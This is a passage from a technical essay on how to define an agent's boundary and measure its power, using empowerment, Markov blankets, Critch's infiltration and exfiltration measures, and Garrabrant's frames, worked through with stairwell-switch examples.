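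In one simulation, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums, and each of two agents could turn only its own pendulum. When each maximised its own empowerment, a much stronger agent tended to stand upright and hold the weaker one down. Agents of similar strength could both stand upright, though each then usually had less empowerment than a dominant agent. When one agent instead maximised the other's empowerment, the other could stand upright even if it was too weak to do so alone.

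Another simulation used 125 agents that tended to turn towards the average direction of their neighbours. When they followed only that rule, they soon all moved the same way, and their average empowerment over their own headings fell. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. In an earlier study by Charlesworth and Turner, agents maximised the number of different views they could reach, and they flocked together. Whether agents that seek influence group together or split up can therefore depend on what they sense.

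Maximising another agent's influence also differs from maximising one's own influence over that agent. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) designs computer-controlled opponents in games using *transfer empowerment*, the capacity of the channel from one agent's actions to another's later observations. This measures power over the other agent, whereas the helpful pendulum increased the other's power to move itself. In a flock of 100 agents, 99 maximised the empowerment of a single leader. The leader's empowerment rose and it moved against the rest, while the 99 lined up with one another and gave up their own freedom of direction.

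## Boundaries defined by the information that crosses them

Empowerment and plasticity measure influence through an interface, so someone has to define the interface first. Some researchers try to find it in the behaviour of the world by looking for a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Anyone who knows these variables learns nothing more about the inside by examining the outside.

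### Markov blankets in a network

Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988 for *Bayesian networks*, which resemble causal graphs, except that an arrow need only mean that one variable's probabilities depend directly on another. Let $Z$ be some of the variables, $B$ a set of others, and $S$ all the rest. $B$ is a Markov blanket for $Z$ if

$$p(z,s\mid b)=p(z\mid b)\,p(s\mid b),$$

which is the same as $I(Z;S\mid B)=0$. Some authors reserve the name for the smallest such set. It consists of the parents of $Z$, the children of $Z$, and the children's other parents, or *co-parents*.

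In the stairwell, arrows run from both switches to the lamp, so the lamp is the bottom switch's child and the top switch is its co-parent. If two separate coin tosses set the switches, the top switch has no influence on the bottom one, but it still belongs in the bottom switch's blanket. Someone who knows only that the lamp is lit can't tell whether the bottom switch is up, but they can if they also know the top switch's position. The size of the electricity bill then adds no information about the bottom switch.

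Markov blankets reduce the computation needed to estimate variables in large networks. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with 18 hidden variables, one of which has a blanket of six. A standard method of estimating that variable then has to average over only those six variables instead of all 17 others. This use of blankets does not concern organisms or agents. Every variable in every network has a blanket, so having one does not distinguish an organism, such as a bacterium, from an object such as a light switch.

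### From a calculating aid to a cell membrane

The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave Markov blankets a much larger role. His *free energy principle* describes living things as systems that minimise free energy, which roughly means that they avoid observations that are improbable under their own model of the world. This account requires a boundary between the living thing and its surroundings, and Friston used a Markov blanket as that boundary in a 2013 paper, *Life as we know it*.

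In the paper, Friston simulates a primordial soup. Particles move through a viscous fluid and exert short-range Newtonian and electrochemical forces on one another, although a third of them exert no electrochemical force on the rest. Once the soup seems to have settled, Friston draws an arrow from each particle to every particle it affects electrochemically. He takes the eight most densely connected particles as the interior, and their parents, children and co-parents as the blanket. The blanket divides into *sensory* states, which carry influence inward, and *active* states, which carry it outward. In a picture of the soup, the blanket particles surround the interior as a membrane surrounds a cell.

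Bruineberg and colleagues object that this mistakes a feature of a model for a feature of the world. The blanket belongs to the network, and the network reflects Friston's choices. He left out the Newtonian forces without giving a reason, and he chose the interior before looking for its blanket. A cluster's blanket would also be expected to surround it when forces are short-range and the soup is dense. They therefore distinguish *Pearl blankets*, which are part of a model, from *Friston blankets*, which are supposed to be part of the world. Friston blankets require extra assumptions that do not follow from the mathematics of Pearl blankets.

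Their example of the knee-jerk reflex shows that a blanket can also put the boundary in an odd place. A doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can each activate the spinal neurons that make the leg kick. If the brain's command is the interior, the spinal neurons are its child and the hammer is a co-parent, which makes the hammer part of the patient's blanket. The same problem arises if the spinal neurons are the interior, because the leg's movement is then their child and anyone else who might push the leg becomes a co-parent.

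The result also depends on how detailed the model is. A coarse network has an arrow from the hammer to the spinal neurons. A finer one puts the tendon and the sensory nerve in between, and a still finer one adds the chemicals at the last synapse. Each refinement changes which variable is the nearest cause, and so moves the system's sensory boundary.

The paper drew dozens of published commentaries. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) accept that nobody should infer facts about the world from a blanket used as a tool, but they see a continuum between the two readings rather than the sharp divide that Bruineberg and colleagues see. In *The empire strikes back*, Ramstead (2021) disputes the division into Pearl and Friston blankets. In *Maps and territories, smoke, and mirrors*, Friston (2022) discusses whether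 the two kinds of blanket are different things, whether anyone uses blankets in an ontological sense, and whether one blanket is privileged over the others.

For measuring power, the most important question is whether one blanket is privileged. A cell, an organ and a person can each have a blanket, and a theory of agents could reasonably allow all three. But then we can't use the blanket to decide whose power to measure. The two sides have moved closer on this point. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, write that a blanket marks only one possible way to divide a system into two interacting parts. We can still use the blanket condition to check a division that someone has already proposed.

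### Infiltration and exfiltration

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, turns that check into a measurement. Critch, who works on AI safety, wanted a definition of a living system's boundary that applies to cells, people and nations alike. The definition treats the world as a Markov chain, in which the complete state $W_t$ at one time step gives the probabilities of the next. It then splits every state into four components, leaving nothing out and counting nothing twice:

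- $V$, the interior, which Critch calls the *viscera*
- $A$, the *active boundary*, the features of the boundary that the interior mainly controls, such as a person's movements
- $P$, the *passive boundary*, the features of the boundary that the environment mainly controls, such as the light reaching a person's eyes
- $E$, the environment, which is everything else

The components need not occupy separate regions of space. Influence should pass inward only through $P$ and outward only through $A$, and two quantities measure how far a real system departs from this:

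$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Infil}&=\underset{t}{\mathrm{Agg}}\ \ I\big(V_{t+1},A_{t+1};\,E_t\mid V_t,A_t,P_t\big)\\
\mathrm{Exfil}&=\underset{t}{\mathrm{Agg}}\ \ I\big(E_{t+1},P_{t+1};\,V_t\mid E_t,A_t,P_t\big)
\end{aligned}$$

*Infiltration* is the information the environment provides about the system's next interior and actions, beyond what the system's present interior, actions and perceptions already provide. *Exfiltration* is the information the interior provides about the next environment and perceptions, beyond what the present environment and boundary provide. $\mathrm{Agg}$ combines the values from each time step into one number, such as their average or maximum. If both quantities are zero, the boundary is perfect. Critch expects real boundaries to be imperfect and calls them "approximate directed Markov blankets".

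Suppose a machine's interior is a single bit of memory, and a magnet outside flips the bit at every step when the magnet is on. The machine has no sensor for the magnet. If the magnet is on at random one step in ten, someone who knows the present bit is still uncertain about the next one, and knowing the magnet's state removes that uncertainty. Infiltration is therefore the entropy of the magnet's state, 0.47 bits per step. If the magnet is on at random half the time, infiltration is 1 bit per step.

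Including time in the definition allows the system to have a memory. Suppose someone learns the result of a distant coin toss from a letter. The next day the letter is gone, but the person remembers the result and the coin still lies where it fell. The interior and the environment now share 1 bit that nothing in the boundary accounts for, so the boundary at that moment is not a Markov blanket in Pearl's sense. Infiltration is still zero, because the bit entered through perception and no new information has entered by another route.

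Critch's components resemble a Cartesian frame extended over time, with the agent divided into an interior and a boundary. Garrabrant, commenting on the post, praised Critch's version for separating what enters from what leaves, since the usual blanket condition stays the same if the inside and the outside are swapped. But Garrabrant doubted that every boundary splits neatly into $A$ and $P$, because the inside and the outside may both control a feature, or neither may. When two people shake hands, for example, the pressure on each palm depends on both of them. Critch suggested using the *Shapley value*, a game-theoretic method for dividing credit among joint contributors, to decide which side controls each feature more.

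Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, also treats separation as a matter of degree. He assigns each point in space a number between 0 and 1 that measures how close the inside and the outside are to being independent, given a local blanket, whereas Critch's two numbers describe a whole system over a period of time.

### Decisions that preserve the boundary

So far, the definition would fit any well-insulated object. Critch adds that the system must make decisions. A *decision rule* $r$ gives probabilities for the next interior and action from the present interior, action and perception:

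$$r(V_{t+1},A_{t+1}\mid V_t,A_t,P_t).$$

The rule leaves out $E_t$, so it describes the system as if nothing outside affected its choices except through perception. Critch scores a rule by its *description error*, the gap between its predictions and what the system does. One way to measure the gap is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true probabilities from the rule's. A low error doesn't mean the system decides well, since a rule that perfectly predicts someone's foolish choices has an error of zero.

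If a rule describes the system perfectly, infiltration must be zero. With the Kullback–Leibler measure, the lowest error any rule can achieve at a given step equals the infiltration at that step. The best rule for the machine with the magnet is "flip the bit with probability 0.1". The error is $-\log_2 0.9\approx0.15$ bits when the magnet is off, which is nine steps out of ten, and $-\log_2 0.1\approx3.32$ bits when it is on. The average is 0.47 bits, the same as before. Infiltration can therefore be read as the part of a system's behavior that no description of it as a self-contained decision-maker can capture.

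The rule must also keep describing the system over time. A cell that pumps out water when it swells keeps its membrane intact, so the same rule still fits it an hour later. A rule under which the cell swelled until it burst would soon have nothing to describe. Critch counts a rule as a good fit for a period if its total error over the period is small, which requires that the system's own choices do not undermine the rule. The definition is deliberately circular, because the system's decisions must preserve, among other things, its ability to keep making decisions of this kind. Critch justifies the requirement by selection, since systems that keep themselves going last longer and there are therefore more of them to observe.

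The environment has a counterpart, the *situation rule*, which predicts the next environment and perceptions without using the interior. It works well when exfiltration is low. If the rule keeps working, the surroundings stay hospitable, which Critch interprets as the system having a niche. The system survives only if both rules keep working.

Critch allows decision rules that settle for what is good enough, and does not assume, as Friston does, that organisms minimise surprise or anything else. This makes the definition easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy. For example, the core of a boulder changes only through its surface, and the rule "stay much the same" describes the boulder well for thousands of years. Excluding the boulder would require saying which rules count as decision-making, which Critch deliberately leaves open.

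### Openings that the system chooses

Living things sometimes open their boundaries on purpose. Critch imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that exchange DNA. Alex opens its boundary by following its own decision rule and leaves Bailey's rule working, so Bailey can decide whether to open too. When both open, DNA crosses both boundaries, but Critch does not call this a violation because each crossing follows from the decision rule of the organism receiving the DNA.

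The total infiltration can't show this difference by itself, but it can if we split it into two parts. Suppose a cell opens in half of all time steps, and each time one of two equally likely genes comes in from outside. Let $O$ record whether the cell opens and $G$ which gene enters, if any. Writing $X$ for the cell's present interior, actions and perceptions,

$$I(O,G;E\mid X)=I(O;E\mid X)+I(G;E\mid O,X).$$

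| | Who opens the cell? | Which gene enters? | Total infiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cell opens by its own rule | 0 bits | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| A virus breaks in at random | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | 1.5 bits |

The second term is the same in both cases, because a new gene carries information that is new to the cell whether or not the cell let it in. The first term is zero only when the opening follows from the cell's own state. This calculation illustrates Critch's idea but is not part of the definition, which does not score consent separately.

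It also shows how a trick could pass for consent. A virus that imitates a nutrient may get the cell to open by the cell's own rule. The false signal arrives through $P$, so the first term is zero, just as it is for Alex and Bailey. Distinguishing the trick from consent would require knowing what the signal normally means to the cell, which neither infiltration nor the decision rule includes.

### Closed boundaries and power

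Infiltration and exfiltration are two of the four routes between an agent and its surroundings. The measures of power described so far use only the other two, which pass through the interface.

| Route | What it is | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Environment to interior, through $P$ | Perception | Plasticity, for its effect on actions |
| Environment to interior or actions, bypassing $P$ | Intrusion | Infiltration |
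| Interior to environment, through $A$ | Action | Empowerment, for the effect of actions on what follows |
| Interior to environment, bypassing $A$ | Leakage | Exfiltration |

When influence bypasses the interface, a measure of power can assign power to the wrong party. Suppose the top switch is fixed, and every evening a stranger grips the resident's wrist and moves the bottom switch according to a coin toss. Empowerment is calculated as if anyone could set the hand's position from outside, so the channel from hand to lamp still has a capacity of 1 bit, even though the resident's wishes no longer affect the lamp. Infiltration is 1 bit per evening, because the coin toss determines the next action whatever the resident wants or sees.

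A person with low infiltration can still be under someone else's power. If the stranger instead calls out the result of the toss and the resident always obeys, the stranger controls the lamp just as completely. Infiltration is zero because the order arrives through the resident's ears, and the resident now has 1 bit of plasticity per evening. By Dahl's measure, the stranger's power over the resident is 1 in both cases.

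Garrabrant offers a more ambitious reading in *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022), a response to Critch that is mainly about whether to divide up the world's objects or its features. A physical wall keeps things in and out. If we set the physical objects aside, a pattern of independence remains. Stopping outside features from controlling the inside protects the inside's *free will*, which would correspond to low infiltration. Keeping inside information from getting out protects its *privacy*, which would correspond to low exfiltration.

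The obedient resident shows how weak this form of free will is, since it rules out someone physically moving the resident's hand but not someone telling the resident what to do. Privacy is weak in the same way. A scanner that reads someone's thoughts directly causes exfiltration, but a neighbour who sees the lamp and works out that the resident is home does not, because the resident's own action conveyed that information. If an agent's every action depends on its thoughts, a patient observer could learn a great deal while exfiltration stays at zero.

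This limits what the definition can show about manipulation. An advertisement designed to exploit a weakness and an honest warning both arrive through the eyes. We could try to exclude manipulation by narrowing $P$ to influences that a person knowingly takes in, which would leave out the covert part of the advertisement. But that requires deciding in advance which influences are legitimate, whereas Critch aimed to define boundaries using information and causation, without relying on anyone's particular preferences.

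### A crossing that never takes place

Mutual information depends on how often things happen as well as on what would happen. In the example of the machine and the magnet, the bit always flips when the magnet is on, but the mutual information changes with how often the magnet is on.

| How often the magnet is on | Infiltration per step | Capacity of the channel from magnet to bit |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time, at random | 1 bit | 1 bit |
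| One step in ten, at random | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| One step in a hundred, at random | 0.08 bits | 1 bit |
| Never | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Always | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Measured infiltration is zero if the magnet is never on, even though switching it on would directly change the machine's memory. It is also zero if the magnet is always on, even though the magnet then flips the bit at every step. Because the magnet never changes, an observer would find that "flip every time" predicts the bit perfectly and would mistake this for the machine's own rule.

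A sensor can also hide a crossing. Suppose one switch turns on both the magnet and an indicator light that the machine detects. The light already shows whether the bit is about to flip, so the magnet adds no information and infiltration is zero. The flip appears to be the machine's response to the light. Someone could intervene by running the magnet with the light disconnected, and would then see that the magnet causes the flip.

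These errors all go in one direction as long as the four components describe the world completely, as Critch assumes. Infiltration is then positive only if two states of the environment that both sometimes occur lead to different probabilities for the next interior or action. Positive infiltration therefore always reflects a real dependence, while zero infiltration may mean only that nothing has tested the boundary. If the model leaves out a common cause, infiltration can also be positive without a real dependence. For example, if a storm makes a street lamp flicker and stops a resident's clock, a record that omits the storm would make it seem that the flickering lamp stopped the clock.

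Deciding whether something has a boundary at all also depends on which histories we consider. In a room of still air where nothing changes, every imaginary sphere has zero infiltration because there is no uncertainty to remove. A soap bubble in the same room also has zero infiltration, so the measure does not distinguish it from an imaginary sphere. It would distinguish them if our probabilities included draughts and dust. One could insist on the true probabilities for the actual world, but anyone testing a simulated creature has to choose what it can encounter.

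This is the argument for a causal definition, based on what happens to the interior when someone sets the environment from outside while holding perception fixed. Critch's model already has the transition probabilities this definition needs, which cover every possible state of the world, including those that never occur. The definition would compare these probabilities directly instead of weighting them by how often each state occurs.

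Empowerment takes that step for the agent's own influence by maximising over every way of choosing the input. The last column of the table illustrates the same step for intrusion, with the environment as the sender and the interior as the receiver. It shows the most information that someone controlling the magnet could send when $V$, $A$ and $P$ are held fixed. This maximum is 1 bit in every row, whatever the magnet usually does.

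However, maximising over everything the environment might do is too strict as a test of whether a boundary exists. A surgeon or a bullet could reach the interior of any human, so every human boundary would fail the test, much as one possible meteor removes every guarantee in a Cartesian frame. A usable causal definition has to restrict the interventions, perhaps to those that some stable mechanism could bring about. It would then count a magnet that any passer-by might switch on, but not a precisely arranged scattering of the machine's atoms.

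DeepMind (2022) defined agents causally, as systems that adapt when the effects of their actions change, and described an experimental procedure for detecting this capacity, which MacDermott and colleagues also emphasise. Mr Jones with his sprinkler passes this test, and a boulder does not. Because the test concerns what a system does rather than what gets into it, it complements infiltration but does not replace it.

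### Agents that move

Another objection is that an agent that moves can't have a Markov blanket at all. Demski (2023), in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, credits the argument to Sam Eisenstat. Suppose a causal network describes the physical world, with a node for each place at each time. A blanket is a fixed set of nodes, so it can bound an agent that sits still or follows a predictable path, but not one that moves in response to what it meets, as most agents do.

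Suppose a woodlouse will be on either the left or the right floor tile at noon, whichever is darker. A boundary around the left tile at noon misses the woodlouse half the time, while one around both tiles always contains it but also includes much of the floor. So no fixed set of places and times contains the woodlouse and nothing else.

Waiting to see which way the woodlouse goes doesn't help, because a blanket is a property of the probabilities before anyone learns the values of the variables. Once every value is known, no variable provides further information, so every set of variables would trivially be a blanket. We could build a model with a single node that represents the woodlouse wherever it is, but then we would have to identify the agent before looking for its blanket.

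John Wentworth replied that this uses too narrow a notion of a blanket. A blanket can be any random variable, not just a set of nodes in a network, provided that the inside and the outside are independent given its value. One such variable could be the temperature at the woodlouse's skin, which is a complicated function of the whole physical state because the skin keeps moving. Wentworth had made the same point earlier in a comment on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), adding that keeping track of the moving parts would be tricky. Demski then added a note to the post saying that the argument rested on an unnecessary assumption that the blanket must relate neatly to a causal model.

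This reply works for Critch's definition, because that definition obtains $V$, $A$, $P$ and $E$ by applying functions to the whole state of the world. Such a function can pick out the woodlouse's skin whichever tile the woodlouse is on.

The reply has a drawback, which Demski and Eisenstat noted after the withdrawal. When a blanket is a set of nodes in a causal network, the arrows show which way influence runs. An arbitrary function of the world's state has no such arrows, and Critch needs the direction of influence to distinguish perception from action. It is also unclear what it would mean to intervene on "skin temperature" when the term refers to different tiles in different histories. A possible remedy is to build a second, higher-level causal model and require every intervention in it to match some intervention on the physical one. The smaller problem that remains after the withdrawn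 objection, which the magnet also raises, is that causation is harder to define than independence for a moving boundary.

### Finding moving boundaries in data

Beck and Ramstead's algorithm finds moving boundaries without needing them marked beforehand. They point out that earlier work usually assumed that a Markov blanket always consists of the same components. This assumption made it seem that flames, travelling waves and living creatures could not have blankets, because they all exchange matter with their surroundings.

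Their starting point is a set of equations for how an environment $s$, a boundary $b$ and an interior $z$ change over time:

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=f_s(s,b)+\eta_s,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=f_b(s,b,z)+\eta_b,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=f_z(b,z)+\eta_z.$$

The $\eta$ terms are independent noise. The environment does not appear in the interior's equation, nor the interior in the environment's, so each affects the other only through the boundary. The paths of the interior and the environment are therefore independent given the boundary's whole path over time. Their states at a single moment are generally not independent given only the boundary's state at that moment, even after the system has settled into a steady pattern, for much the same reason that the remembered letter breaks a blanket at a single moment.

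The algorithm receives measurements of many small elements, such as the positions of particles. It labels each element as environment, boundary or interior, and searches for simple large-scale laws that link the three groups. The labels and the laws are both unknown at the start, so the algorithm alternates between improving its estimate of each. The labels can change over time, provided the changes preserve the blanket structure. The statistical method favours simple descriptions, so it tends to choose divisions that make the overall motion easy to summarise.

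One of the four systems Beck and Ramstead tested was a burning fuse. Each piece of the fuse is first unburnt, then part of the flame, then ash, so the flame persists while its material keeps changing. A fixed boundary would have to surround one piece of the fuse, whereas labels that change over time can follow the flame. Beck and Ramstead report that the algorithm also correctly labelled the parts of a Newton's cradle (the desk toy with a row of swinging balls), the Lorenz attractor (a standard example of chaotic motion) and a simulated cell.

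This answers Demski's original worry in practice, at least for simple systems, but most of the things the algorithm finds are not agents. Swapping $s$ and $z$ leaves the equations in the same form, so they don't distinguish the agent from its environment. Abel and colleagues' definitions have the same limitation. Beck and Ramstead define an object's type by the statistics of its boundary's path, which include both how the object responds to its environment and how the environment responds to it, so the same object can count as a different type in different surroundings. The algorithm also learns from observations, so it can't detect a magnet that stayed off throughout the recording.

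In *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, Zarncke (2025) tried a simpler method on simulated agents, small machines that follow fixed rules in a shared environment. The program groups variables that share a lot of information and tests whether each group has a blanket, allowing a little leakage because all real boundaries leak. If the test fails, the program tries again with fewer, larger groups. Finally, it sorts each group's variables into inputs, outputs and internal states.

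Agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted soon merged into one. Several solar panels that responded identically to the sun would also count as a single agent, however far apart they were. Zarncke found this surprising at first but came to think it made sense. The merging of interacting agents is a more serious problem for measuring power, because one agent's power over another requires the kind of interaction that makes the two hard to separate. If the people at the two ends of the stairwell kept responding to each other's switches, the method might count them as one agent.

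## How measured power depends on where the boundary is drawn

How much power an agent has over the lamp depends on whether we count the people at the two stairwell switches as one agent or two, even though the wiring is the same either way.

### Taking in the second switch

A resident who sets the bottom switch without seeing the top one can ensure neither light nor darkness. Garrabrant defines an operation called *internalising*, which moves a choice from the environment into the agent. If the top switch moves into the agent, the agent becomes the household, with four options:

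| Household's option | Lamp |
|---|---|
| Both up | Dark |
| Bottom up, top down | Lit |
| Bottom down, top up | Lit |
| Both down | Dark |

The environment now has only one option, so the table has one column of results, and the household controls the lamp completely. If a coin toss previously set the top switch, empowerment over the lamp has risen from 0 bits to 1.

An agent widened in this way keeps every guarantee it had. Let $x$ be the agent's original choice, $y$ the choice added to the agent, and $z$ everything that stays outside. If some $x$ makes a property true for every $y$ and $z$, then that $x$ combined with any $y$ makes it true for every $z$.

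However, a wider agent doesn't always have full control. Suppose the environment also decides whether a fuse blows. Once the household takes over the top switch, the environment still has four options, because it can decide about the fuse separately for each position of that switch. One is to blow the fuse in both positions, so the household can ensure darkness but not light.

### Moving the cut inwards

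The boundary can also move the other way, so that the agent's hand, or even its nerves, belong to the environment. Suppose an inner signal $W$ affects the action $A$, which affects the outcome $O$, with no feedback and no other route from $W$ to $O$. Nothing else that influences $O$ may influence $A$. Once we know the action, the inner signal then tells us nothing more about the outcome, so $I(W;O\mid A)=0$. We can split the information that $W$ and $A$ together give about $O$ in two ways:

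$$I(W,A;O)=I(A;O)+I(W;O\mid A)=I(W;O)+I(A;O\mid W).$$

Setting $I(W;O\mid A)$ to zero gives

$$I(W;O)=I(A;O)-I(A;O\mid W)\le I(A;O).$$

This is the *data-processing inequality*. It holds for every way of choosing $W$, and $I(A;O)$ never exceeds the capacity of the channel from action to outcome. The capacity from the inner signal to the outcome therefore cannot exceed that capacity either. Moving the cut inwards along such a chain can lower empowerment but cannot raise it.

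For example, suppose the top switch is fixed. The nerves carry the decision to the hand, the hand sets the bottom switch, and the lamp responds to that switch. Suppose also that each of these three steps fails one time in ten, independently of the others.

| What counts as the agent's action | Chance of the wrong result | Dahl's $M$ | Empowerment over the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| The switch's position | 10% | 0.80 | 0.53 bits |
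| The command reaching the hand | 18% | 0.64 | 0.32 bits |
| The decision in the brain | 24% | 0.51 | 0.20 bits |

The result can reverse if a device between the two boundaries has another input. Suppose a coin toss sets the top switch every evening, and a device reads it and sets the bottom switch to put the lamp in the state the resident requests. If the agent's action is the position of the bottom switch, chosen without seeing the top one, its empowerment over the lamp is 0 bits. If the action is the resident's request and the device belongs to the environment, empowerment is 1 bit. The inner boundary gives more power because the device can respond to the top switch. The inequality doesn't apply because the request still gives information about the lamp even when the bottom switch's position is known.

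### Teams and commitments

Garrabrant uses *subagents* to describe how smaller agents fit inside larger ones. Suppose the larger agent has options $A$ and its environment has options $E$. A smaller agent chooses $b$, the rest of the larger agent chooses $f$, and together they select an option $b\star f$ in $A$. From the smaller agent's point of view, the environment consists of both $f$ and $e$, and the resulting world is

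$$b\diamond(f,e)=(b\star f)\cdot e.$$

In the household, $b$ is the position of the bottom switch, $f$ is the position of the top one, and $b\star f$ is the pair. Similarly, in a company, if a personal assistant is a subagent of the sales department, and the sales department is a subagent of the company, then the assistant is also a subagent of the company. The assistant need not be a subagent of the finance department.

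A *multiplicative* subagent is like a team member, whose choice combines with those of the other members. An *additive* subagent faces the same environment as the larger agent but has fewer options. A commitment can make a person an additive subagent of her former self. For example, the driver who commits to never using the countryside road loses her control over how good the trip is.

Garrabrant proves that every subagent relation combines these two kinds. The larger agent commits to a smaller set of options, and the subagent is a member of the committed team. If the household adopts a rule that the top switch always stays down, the resident at the bottom switch controls the lamp. Without the rule, that resident controls nothing if they can't see the top switch. Both versions of the resident are subagents of the same household, so a member's power depends partly on what the rest of the team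 has ruled out.

### Optimal behaviour depends on the cut

The boundary also affects measures built on optimal policies. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a program that plays video games from the screen image, which it shrinks before passing it to a neural network. If the shrinking step belongs to the agent, the optimal policy may rely on details of the full image that the network never receives, but if it belongs to the environment, the optimal policy can use only the shrunken image.

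The expected return of a fixed policy does not depend on where the boundary is drawn, because anyone can measure it by running the policy and averaging the rewards. But the optimal policy and its value can change, and so can the *Bellman error*, the gap between a predicted value and the value implied by the next reward and the next prediction. Jiang's smallest example has one action and two equally common situations, which give rewards of 1 and 0. A program always predicts 0.5. If the two situations count as different states, every prediction is off by 0.5. If the step that makes them indistinguishable belongs to the environment, there is one state with an average reward of 0.5, and the Bellman error is zero. A standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least −0.5 under the first description and at least 0.5 under the second, although the program's average reward is 0.5 under both.

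POWER averages optimal values, so it depends on the boundary too. Suppose a robot's camera shows the top switch, which is set each evening by a coin toss, but the robot's software crops the switch out of the image. With independent uniform rewards for light and darkness, the robot's POWER is 0.67 if the software belongs to the agent and 0.50 if it belongs to the environment, even though the robot behaves the same way in both cases.

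Jiang also shows that a policy that is optimal for one boundary can be useless to a learner with a different one. In a version with the lamp, the neighbour leaves the top switch up on 90% of evenings if a resident asks in the morning, and on half of evenings otherwise. A resident who can't see the switch should ask, then keep the bottom switch down. A resident who can see it gets light every evening anyway, so has no reason to ask. A robot that copies the second resident but can't see the switch would never learn to ask.

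Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, describes a further difficulty in a game with several agents and rules that never change. If the other agents count as part of one agent's environment, that environment changes as they learn, even if the agent itself learns nothing. Averaging over the others' policies still gives the right probabilities for any episode in which those policies stay fixed.

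In the stairwell, suppose the neighbour first sets the top switch at random, later leaves it up on 80% of evenings, and finally always leaves it up. The empowerment of a resident who can't see the switch rises from 0 bits to 0.28 and then to 1. The household's empowerment stays at 1 bit throughout.

### Is agency relative to a frame?

Abel and colleagues go further and argue that whether something is an agent at all depends on a frame, which consists of four commitments: a boundary, a way to decide whether the system is the source of its own actions, a way to tell meaningful goals from trivial ones, and a choice of which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

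They take the example of a person holding a stick from the physicist Niels Bohr. Depending on the activity, the stick may count as part of the agent or part of the environment. This choice affects what the person can guarantee. Suppose the person can reach a high switch only with the stick. If the stick is part of the agent, the person can guarantee flipping the switch. If it is part of the environment, somebody might take it away, which adds a column in which the switch stays as it was.

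Their other main example is a thermostat. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having that goal, so we need some further principle to decide whether it has a meaningful goal. Whether a thermostat adapts also depends on how the observer defines adaptation. One observer may count any change in output, while another may say that a device that always gives the same output for the same input never adapts.

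Parts of this argument have mathematical support. Jiang's examples prove that important quantities can change with the boundary. Abel and colleagues cite one of Jiang's numbered propositions for this, but that proposition instead shows that a finite sample can't always reveal whether a set of candidate value functions contains the right one. Behaviour alone also can't identify a goal, because a reward function equal to zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour.

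Abel and colleagues describe their arguments for the general conclusion as "purely philosophical", and leave a precise definition of a frame and a formal proof to future work. The weakest step is the inference that the choice of frame is arbitrary because several frames are possible. Velocity also depends on a frame, but physicists have exact rules for converting it from one frame to another. The result that widening an agent preserves its guarantees is a modest rule of this kind for power. Abel and colleagues do not offer such rules for agency, and leave open how to choose a frame.

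### Dividing objects or factoring states

The boundaries so far divide the world's objects or processing steps into two groups. *Boundaries vs Frames* contrasts dividing objects with *factoring* the set of possible states, which means describing each state by independent coordinates, some for the agent and the rest for the environment. Every division of objects gives a factoring, because we can list the states of the objects on each side, but not every factoring comes from a division of objects.

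The stairwell example shows why. Its two switches have four possible states, which we can describe with three yes-or-no questions: is the bottom switch up, is the top switch up, and is the lamp lit? The answers to any two can vary independently and together determine the state, so there are three ways to factor the four states. Only the factoring into bottom switch and top switch separates the two switches. Factoring into "bottom switch" and "lamp lit" is just as valid mathematically, even though the lamp depends on both switches.

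Garrabrant prefers factoring because genes, memes and algorithms don't have clear physical boundaries. A gene has copies in many bodies, a meme spreads between people, and an algorithm may run on many computers. Garrabrant expects such informational organisms to gain power relative to physical ones.

Suppose identical robots stand at the two switches, running the same deterministic program on the same inputs, and neither can tell which end it is at. They always choose the same position, so the lamp stays dark. If we draw the boundary around the bottom robot's body, the top robot counts as a separate environment that might do anything, and the resulting table wrongly lists two lit outcomes as possible. If we treat the program as the agent, it has two options, both switches up or both down, and neither lights the lamp. If each robot could tell which end it is at, the program would have four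 options and full control of the lamp.

Critch replied that he also meant his own concept of a boundary to cover cases such as social boundaries, which are hard to describe as divisions of particles. He proposed the word "part" for a piece of the world's objects and "factor" for a piece of its state description. Garrabrant agreed completely, so the dispute was mainly about words.

There may be no single best factoring. Garrabrant had hoped to find one underlying factoring of the world, but came to think that we may need several frames with no common refinement. In the stairwell, for example, no finer factoring underlies both "bottom switch and top switch" and "bottom switch and lamp", because four states allow at most two independent yes-or-no questions.

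### The circularity

To measure an agent's control, we need a boundary that determines which events are its actions. But many accounts use control to find the boundary. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, describes the boundary as "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge". Critch's active boundary consists of features that the interior mainly controls. We also have to specify an interface before we can apply a test for agency that requires positive empowerment and plasticity.

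The textbook's rule is useful to an engineer building a robot, but it gives odd results when used to measure power. If everything an agent can set at will belongs inside the boundary, then so does a lamp it can reliably switch on and off, as one of its actions. An agent that gains complete control over more of its surroundings would count as a larger agent, still with no complete control over anything outside it. Gupta makes a related point in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggesting that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent's control and understanding grow.

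One could guess a boundary, measure control across it, move the boundary to match, and repeat, but the result may depend on the initial guess. A resident can set the bottom switch at will but not the top one, so a boundary around the resident and the bottom switch satisfies the rule. The household can set both switches at will, so a boundary around the household also satisfies the rule, and measuring control doesn't determine which of the two boundaries to use.

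### Looking for the least leakage

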